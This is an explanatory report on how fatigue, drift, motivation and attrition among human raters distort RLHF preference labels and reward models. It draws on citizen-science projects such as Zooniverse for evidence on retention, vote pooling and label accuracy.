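# Keeping human raters accurate and motivated in long-running AI feedback work

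## What human raters do in AI training, and how their errors reach the model

Companies that build AI models pay raters to compare, score or label items, usually the models' outputs. Other writers call raters annotators, labellers or judges. In the most common task, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. That record is a preference label, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns large numbers of these labels into a training signal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Second, developers combine the rankings where several people saw the same outputs. Third, they use the result to train a reward model, which can score any output. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

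The reward model learns about quality only from the labels. Rating work often lasts weeks or months, and in that time raters tire, lose interest, quit or slowly change their standards. These changes affect the labels, and no later training step automatically undoes the effect.

### From recruitment to reward model

A developer usually starts by finding a vendor that employs or contracts raters. Lambert describes the next steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. The buyer and vendor agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. By week four or five the data should be visibly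 improving the model, though Lambert warns that the process often doesn't go to plan.

Few developers publish what happens inside such a contract, but the Polish consortium behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of language models, did. It drew about 40% of its raters from its own staff and recruited the rest through a test. The 70 applicants scored model answers from 1 to 5, corrected flawed ones and wrote short justifications. The consortium chose those whose scores best matched expert scores and whose reasons were clear. All raters then rated 100 practice items that experts had already labelled and received individual feedback. They moved on to live work only if they agreed with the experts often enough to pass a set threshold.

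In the main task, raters ranked four answers to one prompt, first by correctness and helpfulness, then by secondary qualities such as fluency if the answers were close. Senior reviewers spot-checked each batch for extreme scores, too many ties, inconsistent use of the criteria and signs of fatigue. Software then converted the rankings into pairs. Four ranked answers give up to six pairs, and more if the rater also wrote a better answer by hand. The 8,757 rankings became 55,067 preference pairs, a little over six each. If a tired rater rushes a ranking, it enters the dataset as about six pairs with correlated errors.

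Entry tests vary considerably between projects. Raters for *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores generated images by how much people are likely to prefer them, had to match the verdict of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs before they could label training data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests, in which only one of the answers is relevant to the prompt. Raters had to pass 85% of these tests before a queue of work could leave the training phase, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed multiple quality or performance checks. Attention tests can catch raters who have stopped reading, but not those who still read and have stopped checking the facts.

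An entry test also measures a rater only at the start. To track accuracy after that, developers mix in gold items, which look like ordinary work but have an answer fixed in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends flagging any rater whose accuracy on gold items drops below a set level. Coyne points out that whoever wrote the answers is treating their own view as the standard. That is reasonable for questions of fact, but much less so when the developer wants to learn what a varied public prefers.

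The other common check is agreement between raters. Two people choosing at random between two answers will agree about half the time, so researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters after correcting for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of its researchers labelled the same 50 comparisons of chatbot answers and agreed on 80%, a kappa of 0.58. On 50 comparisons of summaries, they agreed on 60%, a kappa of 0.21. These samples are small, but low agreement is normal in this work. The paper cites raw agreement of 63% for Anthropic's early helpfulness data.

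*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports much higher agreement, with kappas above 0.8, in a version of the statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But those figures cover only the labels left after the team dropped underperforming raters, outlying labels and the items raters disagreed on most. The team also noticed that one vendor's raters gave strong verdicts ("much better") more often than another's, and suspected that the vendors had trained them differently, perhaps unintentionally. A developer that switched vendors halfway through a project could easily mistake such a difference for a change in the models.

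In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets were skewed in particular directions rather than evenly scattered. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict on those prompts therefore depended on which raters were kept, though this doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts were right.

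### What people still rate in 2026

AI models now do a large part of the labelling. Usually, a developer prompts a strong language model to compare two answers, then trains on its judgments. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30 and a synthetic example, including the conversation itself, one to two cents. At equal budgets of up to $1,000, models trained on human labels never beat those trained on synthetic data. At $13,000, human labels beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of three models, but on summarisation for none. A language model also judged which trained model was better, so some of the synthetic data's advantage may come from the judge and the synthetic labels favouring similar answers. The human price is also a rough estimate, which the researchers derived from a 2022 project, and it covers only labour.

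The case for using models instead of human raters is even stronger for simpler labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found that labels from language models trained better classifiers than human labels did in three of four comparisons, at a tenth of the cost. The study still used people as the standard for measuring everything else.

The leading companies still use people to provide feedback, but nobody outside those companies knows what mix of human and AI preference data they use, as Lambert notes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists three jobs for crowd workers: choosing between outputs, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Details about the workers are scarce. Meta once described how it screened labellers for Llama 2, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found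 no information on how many there were or who they were, and nothing on the subject in Meta's follow-up work.

Experts do much of the newer human work. They grade long answers in their own field and write rubrics. Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers, has a network of more than 5 million of them. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of more than $130 each.

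*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. A rubric splits quality into parts that a judge can check separately, often with a yes or no, whereas a preference label gives one overall verdict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a rubric is turned into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the good criteria met and the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

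Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for a question about a medicine, with three criteria: the correct dose (weight 5), advice on when to seek help (3) and an invented source (−2). An answer with the correct dose, no advice and no invented source earns 5 points for the dose and 2 for avoiding the invented source, or 7/10 = 0.7. The same answer with an invented source earns 0.5. If the doctor, on the fortieth rubric of the week, leaves out the last criterion, both answers earn 5/8, so training doesn't favor the one without the invented source. This omission affects every answer the model tries on that prompt, whereas a careless preference label affects one comparison.

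With the shift to AI feedback, people make fewer judgments, but each one has more influence on the model. People supply gold answers, rubrics, evaluations and verdicts on hard cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues that limited expert effort should go to the hard cases.

### Fatigue, drift, motivation and attrition

Four things can happen to a rater over a long project, and from the outside they can all look like a drop in quality. An imaginary rater, Marta, will illustrate the differences. She starts in March, comparing pairs of answers to medical questions.

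In her first week, Marta looks up every dose in the morning. By the fifth hour she has stopped and picks whichever answer reads better. The next morning she looks up doses again. Her judgments changed because of fatigue, which comes from working for a long time or on many items without adequate rest and is reversed by rest.

Rater drift is a lasting change, over days, weeks or months, in how someone applies the same criteria. For example, a rater who has read several thousand answers by mid-April may have begun to find cautious phrasing irritating. She now marks down answers full of caveats that she would have passed in March, even when she is well rested and the guidelines haven't changed. Drift can also be an improvement, since some raters come to agree more with experts as they learn.

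In May the vendor stops sending feedback. Marta had liked the work for its own sake, because she learned some medicine from it and thought it was useful. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, as opposed to working for a separate reward such as pay. Now that nobody seems to be reading her comments, she puts in less effort. She can judge as well as before and would still find the right answer if it mattered to her.

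Attrition is the loss of raters over time, whether they quit or the project drops them. When a newcomer takes over a departing rater's queue, the labels can change even if no individual's standards do. If strict raters leave sooner than lenient ones, the pool becomes more lenient, and a chart of average scores will look just as it would under drift, where individual raters change their standards.

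Analysts could separate these causes with fairly specific records. Fatigue should rise with hours worked and reset after breaks. Drift should show up when a rater labels the same item twice, weeks apart and rested both times. A loss of motivation should respond to feedback or pay, and the effect of attrition disappears when the analyst compares only raters who stayed throughout. AI feedback adds a complication because, as Lambert explains, developers want labels on answers from their current model, so the answers Marta sees in May come from a newer model than those she saw in March. If the newer answers are closer in quality to one another, agreement will fall even though every rater is working as well as before, and analysts can rule this out only by using repeated items.

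### How a tired rater changes a reward score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and that chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Conversely, if raters choose A with frequency p, the score gap that fits is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

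The usual reading of this model is that every pair has one true preference rate and that individual labels scatter around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, drop that assumption. In their version the scores depend on the rater's state s at the time, so there is a separate preference rate for each state, and training sees the average over whatever mixture of states produced the data:

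P(A preferred to B, in the data) = average over s of P(A preferred to B, given s)

In a hypothetical comparison, answer A is short and correct, while answer B is longer, smoother and wrong about a dose. Rested raters check the answers and choose A 70% of the time, while tired raters judge by appearance and choose A 40% of the time. A reward model trained only on rested raters' labels would score A higher by ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If 30% of the labels come from tired raters, A wins 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61% of comparisons, and the gap drops to 0.45. The two answers tie when two thirds of the labels come from tired raters, and above that share the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

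Collecting more labels does not correct this error. If 30% of raters are tired, a thousand labels will put A's share near 61% and a million will put it almost exactly there, not at the 70% that rested raters would have given. If more than two thirds are tired, extra labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

Random guessing is far less harmful. A rater who clicks without looking chooses A half the time, which pulls the average towards 50% but never below it.

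| Share of labels from tired raters | A's win rate if they choose A 40% of the time | Score gap | A's win rate if they guess | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 61% | 0.45 | 64% | 0.58 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 | 57% | 0.27 |
| 90% | 43% | −0.28 | 52% | 0.08 |

Even when 90% of the labels are guesses, A stays ahead with 52%, and a developer with enough money could recover the ranking by buying more labels. Telling 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,500 labels on this one pair. It is therefore important to find out whether tired raters guess at random or lean toward answers that are longer, more fluent or shown first.

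The final training step can enlarge the difference. Developers normally penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, training multiplies A's odds by 5.4 using labels from rested raters and by 2.4 using the mixture with 30% tired raters. A weaker penalty makes this difference larger. Real training only approximates the optimum, and a reward model that has to fit thousands of pairs at once won't match any single pair exactly.

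All the numbers in this example are invented, as are those in the paper. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no data. They are concerned more with distress than with tiredness, and suspect that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The evidence they cite for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference rating is limited. The algebra holds for any state that pushes choices in a consistent direction. Whether fatigue does this, and how strongly, has to be measured, and later sections discuss that measurement.

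### Errors that raters share

A developer who distrusts single labels can ask several people to rate the same pair. This works well if their mistakes are independent. Raters who work for one vendor, on one schedule, from one ambiguous guideline, will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. If n raters have errors that correlate at r, they carry as much information as

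n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent raters. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.2 count as 10/2.8, or about 3.6. Adding people soon stops paying, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which here is 5. The image project with the artists' test had between 9 and 19 raters judge each pair. At a correlation of 0.2, going from 9 to 19 would raise the effective number from 3.5 to 4.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a larger case, in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of only 0.1 and count as about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the true figure could be much better or worse.

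Correlated errors and a shift in the average are separate problems. In the example above, A's win rate falls to 61% whether or not the tired raters' errors correlate. Correlation makes the estimate less precise than a developer would expect from the number of labels, so the developer will trust the result too much.

Agreement statistics are poor at detecting a shift that all raters share. If a whole pool moves from choosing A 70% of the time to choosing it 30% of the time, two raters drawn from the pool agree 58% of the time both before and after the change. Testing the reward model on held-out labels has the same weakness, since those labels usually come from the same people in the same weeks as the training labels. Gold items detect such shifts better, provided that their answers came from someone outside the pool who worked under different conditions.

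Replacing human raters with a model removes fatigue as a source of error, but if that model learned a bias from human labels, it can pass the bias on to the next model through its preference ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to look for this effect in Tülu 3, an openly available model family, because part of its training used preference ratings from another model, GPT-4o.

A direct test on people would require records of who gave each label, when, after how many hours and after what other work. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they identify raters less reliably and hardly ever record breaks or workload. Citizen science projects, in which unpaid members of the public collect or classify research data, have much better records. For years they have logged who stayed, who left and how good the labels were. Their volunteers choose their own hours and lose no income by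 stopping, so their behaviour is not a straightforward guide to that of contracted raters.

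## Records of volunteer science projects: who stays and how good the labels are

Some of the best records come from Zooniverse, a website where volunteers sort images and transcribe documents for researchers. New volunteers read a short tutorial and then work through items such as photographs of galaxies or pages from old ships' logbooks. Each finished item counts as one classification, whatever the task. For volunteers who log in, researchers can see which days they worked, for how long and how much they did.

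### A small share of volunteers does most of the work

Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, followed all seven projects that Zooniverse launched in 2010, each for its first 180 days. Counting people once for each project they joined, the projects attracted 100,386 participants, who gave 129,540 hours of work. The largest project, Planet Hunters, drew 28,828 people, and the smallest drew 3,186. At $12 an hour, the usual wage of an American undergraduate research assistant, the work would have cost about $1.55 million.

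Participants gave an average of about 1.3 hours each, but few gave close to that. On average across the projects, 27% came back for a second day, with a range from 17% to 40%. The 73% who never returned supplied 15% of the classifications, so the average returning volunteer did roughly fifteen times as much as the average one who didn't return. The most active tenth supplied 79% of the work on average, with a range from 71% to 88%.

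To describe this inequality more fully, Sauermann and Franzoni use a tool from research on incomes, the Lorenz curve. Imagine lining up all the volunteers from the least active to the most active and walking along the line. At each point, the curve gives the share of the total work done by the people already passed. If everyone did the same amount, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the contributions, the further it sags below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient turns the sag into a number:

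Gini = area between the diagonal and the curve / total area under the diagonal

A Gini of 0 means that everyone contributed equally, and it approaches 1 when one person does everything. If the top tenth of contributors did 79% of the work, and everyone within each group did the same amount, the Gini would be 0.69. The average across the seven projects was higher, at 0.85, because contributions also varied greatly within each group. Individual projects ranged from 0.77 to 0.91. Earlier studies of open-source software found values between 0.75 and 0.79, and Wikipedia reaches 0.92 or more.

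Even regular participants came less often over time. Among the 4% of participants with at least seven active days, the average gap between visits grew from 5.2 days after the first visit to 8.3 days after the sixth. Their visits were also short, averaging between 7 and 26 minutes per active day, depending on the project.

Activity was highest just after launch and then declined, with occasional spikes when the organisers sent emails or the press covered the projects. One spike coincided with an article about Planet Hunters in *Time*. People who joined in the first week made up 22% of participants and contributed 33% of the hours, but their work fell off quickly and newcomers didn't make up for it. The labellers in the fifth month were therefore quite a different group from those in the first.

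Jansen, Beukes and colleagues (2024), in *Engaging Citizen Scientists in Biodiversity Monitoring*, found nearly the same concentration over a longer period. Their project, WildLIVE!, asks volunteers to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Bolivia. Over three years, 858 people registered, 504 of them labelled anything, and the 50 most active supplied 78% of the 976,268 labels. The top three together supplied 22%, an average of two labels for every photograph in the collection. If one of those three regularly confuses two species, the mistake will appear throughout the data, and recruiting additional occasional volunteers will do little to reduce its effect.

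### From many votes to one label

Most of these projects show each item to several people and combine their answers, so they don't depend on any one volunteer being right. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) explains how this worked in Snapshot Serengeti, where more than 28,000 volunteers identified animals in camera photographs from Tanzania. The software stopped showing a photograph if the first five people all answered "nothing here", or once ten people had given the same answer. Otherwise it kept showing the photograph until 25 people had named a species.

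The species with the most votes became the label, even if most volunteers had chosen something else. These pooled labels matched experts' verdicts on 97.9% of 3,829 randomly chosen photographs. Agreement was 100% for giraffes but 70% for jackals and 50% for aardwolves, which are rarer or easier to confuse with other animals. Five volunteers per photograph would have been enough to get 90% of the labels right. Accuracy also varies by project. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* compared three projects that pool votes this way and reports 93.5% for AmazonCam Tambopata.

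The spread of votes shows which labels deserve a second look. Swanson and colleagues measured it with an index called evenness:

evenness = −(sum of p × ln p over all species named) / ln S

Here S is the number of different species volunteers named, and p is each species' share of the votes. Unanimous votes score 0, and an equal split scores 1. The wildebeest example scores 0.95, so an expert should probably check it. Wrong labels had much more evenly split votes than correct ones.

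Pooling answers works when volunteers are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. If a question has two possible answers and each volunteer is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of five volunteers will be right 84% of the time, and that of eleven will be right 92% of the time. But if an item misleads people, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of five will be right 32% of the time, and that of eleven 25%.

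The Serengeti volunteers also had to count the animals. In 135 photographs that more than one expert examined, the experts agreed on the number only 74% of the time. The volunteers' median count matched the expert answer 75% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Where a photograph showed animals both near and far away, the counts tended to form two clusters. Swanson and colleagues suspect that some people counted only the foreground and others counted everything. Researchers can resolve that ambiguity with clearer instructions, but not by collecting more votes.

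Preference labels often have this difficulty. A galaxy has the same shape whoever looks at it, so a minority vote is probably a mistake. But if seven raters prefer a short answer from a chatbot and four prefer a thorough one, the four may not be wrong. The majority vote only shows which taste was more common among the people asked, and it can change when the pool of raters does. Some parts of a preference judgment do have a right answer, such as whether a dose is correct, and pooling votes should help there, as it does with wildebeest.

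Majority voting can also exaggerate the preferences that a reward model learns from. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 70% of raters prefer A to B, the score gap between the two answers should be 0.85. If a developer asks eleven people about each of many such pairs and keeps only the majority verdict, A will win 92% of the verdicts and the fitted gap will rise to about 2.5. The developer can avoid this by training on all eleven votes.

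### Volunteers and paid workers on the same photographs

*Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2022) directly compared volunteers with paid workers. Healthy Gulf, a non-profit, wanted people to look for signs of wetland loss in aerial photographs of the Louisiana coast. On each visit, a participant was assigned one pattern, such as shoreline erosion, and judged whether it was present at up to 387 places. The volunteers came through environmental groups and citizen science websites. The paid workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and received $1.30 however many photographs they labelled.

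For the main set of photographs, 835 volunteers and 156 workers took part, and Healthy Gulf's experts supplied the correct answers.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Volunteers, majority vote | 89.6% |
| Volunteers, with as few votes as the workers | 86.5% |
| Mechanical Turk workers, majority vote | 70.4% |
| Answering "no" every time | 67.1% |

The second row matches the number of votes, because volunteers gave 47.9 per photograph and workers only 5.4. Even then, the volunteers were well ahead, and the workers barely beat a rule that ignores the photographs. Gandhi and colleagues also had a second set of photographs, for which experts examined only the cases where the two groups disagreed. The experts sided with the volunteers on 74.6% of these, but this is weak confirmation because answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 75.9%.

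Agreement also predicted accuracy better among the volunteers than among the workers. When at least 90% of volunteers gave the same answer on a photograph in the main set, the experts always agreed with them. When the volunteers split almost evenly, they matched the experts on only 61% of photographs. The workers seldom agreed strongly, and their level of agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that many of the workers were clicking without looking.

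The Dawid-Skene statistical method estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of votes and gives unreliable people less weight. On the main photographs, it raised the workers' accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered the volunteers' by 6.7. On the second set, it lowered both groups' accuracy. The researchers couldn't explain why.

Collecting more votes also had limited value, since volunteer accuracy rose little after five votes per photograph and even less after ten. Most of the benefit came from photographs of medium difficulty, where going from three votes to ten raised accuracy by about ten points. Easy photographs didn't need the extra votes, and on the hardest ones the additional voters were no more likely to be right than the earlier ones.

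The volunteers' 19-point lead is large, but payment may explain only part of it. The study didn't randomly assign people to the two groups. Most of the volunteers took part in the first half of 2021 and the workers in February 2022, and the website's appearance changed in between. The volunteers often cared about the coast or about science, while a flat fee gives workers no financial reason to look carefully. The study also didn't test workers who had passed the marketplace's own quality filter. AI developers who screen raters and check their work can hope for better results. Gandhi and colleagues cite earlier research in which paid workers matched volunteers on simple tasks.

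### Practice and accuracy

Practice seems to make volunteers faster. In six of the seven projects that Sauermann and Franzoni studied, the most active tenth of volunteers worked faster than the rest, and across the projects they took 14% less time per classification. They were generally no faster on their first day, and the gap grew over later visits, which points to learning more than to natural speed. But the records don't include accuracy, so some of the added speed may come from volunteers looking less carefully.

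Gandhi and colleagues plotted each volunteer's accuracy against the number of photographs that volunteer had labelled, found no relationship, and concluded that fatigue probably did little harm. This conclusion is too strong, because the chart compares different people rather than tracking each person over time. Suppose the accuracy of volunteers who stay for a long time falls steadily from 90% to 80%, while those who leave early are right 85% of the time throughout. Both groups average 85%, so the chart is flat even though every long-serving volunteer got worse. The chart can also fail to show learning if people who find the task easy are the first to lose interest.

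In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, volunteers who answered a survey at the end had labelled many more photographs than average, but their accuracy was 79.0%, about ten points below the volunteers' overall figure. The researchers mention fatigue as a possible reason. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether the 79% refers to individual or pooled answers, and individual answers would normally score lower anyway.

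To measure how experience affects accuracy, analysts need to follow the same people over time. They could compare each person's first hundred answers with their next hundred on items of equal difficulty, separately for people who left early and people who stayed. Zooniverse-style projects could do this fairly easily if they included enough items that experts had already labelled.

### Volunteers who labelled text

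Judging writing is closer to the work of AI raters than spotting erosion in photographs. In *Lessons Learned from a Citizen Science Project for Natural Language Processing*, Klie, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to redo part of PERSPECTRUM, a dataset that paid crowdworkers had labelled. Volunteers read a claim and a second statement, then decided whether the statement supported or opposed the claim, and whether mildly or strongly. They could also mark the statement as invalid or skip it.

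In about two months, 98 volunteers gave 1,481 labels and covered 906 of the 11,805 items (7.67%). At that rate the whole dataset would have taken more than two years, though the researchers deliberately limited publicity. Label quality varied with how volunteers had heard about the project. On a simplified version of the labels, university students matched the original dataset 92% of the time and people from academic mailing lists 90%. People from LinkedIn matched it 69% of the time, but there were only four of them. With the full set of labels, students and mailing-list volunteers both scored 82%.

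This comparison used the original dataset as the answer key, so the figures show that volunteers can reproduce checked and corrected paid work, but can't show that they do better than paid workers.

Activity jumped after each call for participants but soon fell again, and a handful of people supplied a large part of the labels. The most active volunteers gave about 80 labels each, which a full-time rater could do in a day. Klie and colleagues write that the vast majority of their volunteers took part in only one session, but they didn't track return visits, so this is more an impression than a measurement.

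The skip button was there because people in a pilot had found it frustrating to have to answer items they couldn't decide. In most groups, volunteers used it on about 10% of items. Snapshot Serengeti, by contrast, left out an "I don't know" option because students in an early trial had overused it. Without such an option, a project gets more answers per hour, but some of them are guesses that can't be told apart from considered judgments.

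### What volunteers did when the task got longer

Cyclone Center, another Zooniverse project, asked volunteers about satellite images of tropical storms. Each image came with three required questions and two to five optional ones. In June 2013 the organisers made all the questions compulsory without warning, which gave researchers an unplanned test.

Barbosu and Gans (2017), in *Storm Crowds*, measured the effect by comparing Cyclone Center with Galaxy Zoo, a similar project that kept its format. They calculated how much weekly activity at Cyclone Center changed from the sixteen weeks before the format change to the sixteen weeks after, then subtracted the change at Galaxy Zoo over the same period. This removes any trend that affected both projects, provided that their activity would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it had in the weeks before the format change.

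The average volunteer had been submitting about 24 images a week, and the new format cut this by about 12. Registered volunteers submitted 21 fewer than their earlier 44 or so, and anonymous ones 3.4 fewer than their earlier 7.4, a drop of nearly half in both groups. The number of images with every question answered didn't clearly change overall. Among anonymous volunteers it rose by 2.6 a week from almost nothing, because they could no longer skip the extra questions.

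The average time per image nearly doubled, from 1.3 to 2.4 minutes. Anonymous volunteers also spent less time on the project than before, relative to Galaxy Zoo. Registered volunteers spent about as much time as before but completed fewer images.

It is harder to tell what happened to quality. Barbosu and Gans had no expert answers, so they measured agreement among volunteers instead. For each question, they squared each answer's share of the votes and added the squares to get an index. If eight of ten people choose one answer and two choose another, the index is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Anonymous volunteers agreed with one another more than registered ones did on every optional question, and Barbosu and Gans take this as a sign of accuracy. But people can agree on a wrong answer. The index is also higher when fewer people vote, and a single vote always scores 1. Agreement was a poor guide to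 accuracy among the Louisiana workers, which is a good reason to be careful with this measure.

The result on quantity is more solid, and it suggests a problem for paid projects. When a developer adds criteria to a rating form, a volunteer can respond by rating fewer items. A paid rater with a fixed quota may instead have to spend less time on each question, and the developer couldn't detect that change from the total number of items rated.

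### Why volunteers leave

Activity records show when people stopped, but not why. Someone who leaves after ten images may be bored or busy, may find the task too hard, or may be happy to have tried it once. Sometimes the project is responsible. Activity in WildLIVE! suffered early on because the team couldn't upload photographs fast enough, and anyone who looked only at the volunteers' records could have mistaken this for a loss of interest. The records also don't show why people stay. Regular volunteers do most of the work, but that doesn't mean a project could turn a casual visitor into a regular by getting them to come back once.

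Surveys give more direct evidence about motives. Dowthwaite, Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship between Basic Psychological Needs and Motivation*, applied self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when an activity meets three needs: autonomy (acting freely), competence (being able to do the task well) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Zooniverse volunteers reported that taking part satisfied these needs more than it frustrated them. Autonomy was the best supported need and relatedness the least. Horizon's *Engaging the Crowds*, a project page from the same team, describes what is probably the same questionnaire, with 2,500 respondents and activity records for 1,800 of them.

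In another survey, of 2,000 volunteers, the strongest motive was a desire to learn, followed by being part of a community, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Citizen science volunteers driven by desire to learn*. This is compatible with the low score for relatedness, since people may want company but find little of it on a website where they work alone.

Autonomy also seems the hardest of the three needs to meet in contract rating, where the guidelines are long and the vendor sets the pace. If autonomy is a large part of what keeps volunteers going, we can't learn much about paid raters from their enthusiasm. But a survey at one point in time can't establish whether feeling free makes people stay longer, because people who have stayed for a long time may have found projects that suit them. *Doing good online*, a study of five projects, linked volunteers' stated motives to their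 recorded activity and retention. This is better than using either kind of data alone, but it still compares people who differ in many other ways.

People who have already left a project rarely answer surveys about it. In WildLIVE!, 121 of the 504 active volunteers responded, and they were presumably keener than the rest, since 85% wanted to continue. Even so, 26% described the work as "monotonous" and 23% as "exhausting", so at least some volunteers keep going when the work tires them.

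### How far this carries over to paid raters

Unlike paid raters, volunteers lose no income by stopping, so many may stop labeling when they get tired. Paid projects may therefore collect more labels from tired raters, and then train on them. This is an inference that none of the studies above tested.

The effect could be large even if volunteers and paid raters tire in the same way. Suppose everyone works well for one hour and is tired after that, but labels at the same speed throughout. If 80 of 100 volunteers leave after the first hour and the other 20 stay for a second, a sixth of the volunteers' labels come from tired people. If paid raters all work four-hour shifts, three quarters of their labels do.

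In the earlier example, rested raters choose the correct answer 70% of the time and tired raters 40%. At those rates, the correct answer wins 65% of the volunteers' comparisons but only 47.5% of the paid raters'. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a project could get good labels from volunteers and then poor ones from equally capable people working a shift.

Dropout can matter this much even though people who never returned supplied only 15% of the classifications in the Zooniverse projects. The regulars, who supplied the rest, also worked in short visits with days between them, so their records contain few labels from the third or fourth hour of work. The missing labels are mostly from long sessions, and reweighting can't recover them.

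There are also reasons to doubt the inference. The Mechanical Turk workers in Louisiana could stop at any time without losing any of the fee, and their labels were still poor, so being unable to leave didn't cause the poor quality. The WildLIVE! volunteers who found the work exhausting were still taking part. Paid raters may also have advantages over volunteers, because they usually get more training and feedback, and they stay long enough to benefit from practice, whereas most volunteers leave after a day.

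The volunteer findings on pooling votes should carry over to AI feedback work, because the arithmetic is the same whoever casts the votes. Treating agreement as accuracy is also just as risky. Return rates and Gini coefficients probably won't carry over, because a vendor can decide who works and how many items each person gets.

To test whether dropout keeps labels made by tired volunteers out of the data, a study would need volunteers and paid raters to label the same items. It would also need to insert gold items, whose correct labels are known, at random points and record the time and order of every label. If volunteers leave because they are tired, their accuracy on gold items should fall shortly before they leave. If it stays level until the end, they are leaving for other reasons, and their departure does little to protect the data.

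Testing this inference on paid raters requires an experiment. A developer could tell a randomly chosen half of its raters that they may end any shift early on full pay, and keep the other half on fixed hours. If the inference is right, the first group will produce fewer but more accurate labels, mainly because they skip the late hours. If they are also more accurate in the first hour, when nobody is tired yet, the freedom to leave is improving their work in some other way, perhaps by making them feel more in control of it.

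## Randomised experiments on keeping volunteers

Zooniverse has run several randomised experiments on its own volunteers. In most of them, researchers varied the messages or images that volunteers saw and measured how much work the volunteers did. Random assignment matters because keen volunteers see more messages anyway, so activity records alone can't show whether a message made anyone keener.

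### Emails to people who had left

The first trial, reported in *Improving Productivity in Citizen Science through Controlled Intervention* (Segal, Simpson and colleagues, 2015), began with a survey of 3,000 Zooniverse volunteers, of whom 257 replied. Of those who replied, 82% had worried about making mistakes, and about a quarter of that group said they had left a project or the whole site. Other respondents had been busy or bored, or had forgotten about the project. Because fewer than 9% of those surveyed replied, the 82% is a poor estimate for volunteers in general, but the researchers used the finding in an email.

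Researchers emailed 847 volunteers from 16 projects who had stopped taking part, a week or two after their last login, and sent nothing to 832 others with similar records. The email thanked the volunteers, explained that occasional errors don't affect the results because many people see each image, and pointed to other projects. More of the emailed group came back, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time if the email had no effect. The paper gives the return rates only in a chart.

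Those who returned didn't stay long. In the emailed group, they were active for an average of 1.5 days and completed a median of 18 further tasks, compared with 1.2 days and 23.5 tasks in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both comparisons include only people who returned, and the email may have brought back some who were less interested to begin with. Since the control group got no email, a reminder without the reassurance might have worked as well.

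### Predicting when someone is about to stop

In *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing* (2016), Segal, Gal and colleagues tried to reach volunteers on Galaxy Zoo, where people classify photographs of galaxies, a few minutes before they left rather than by email afterwards.

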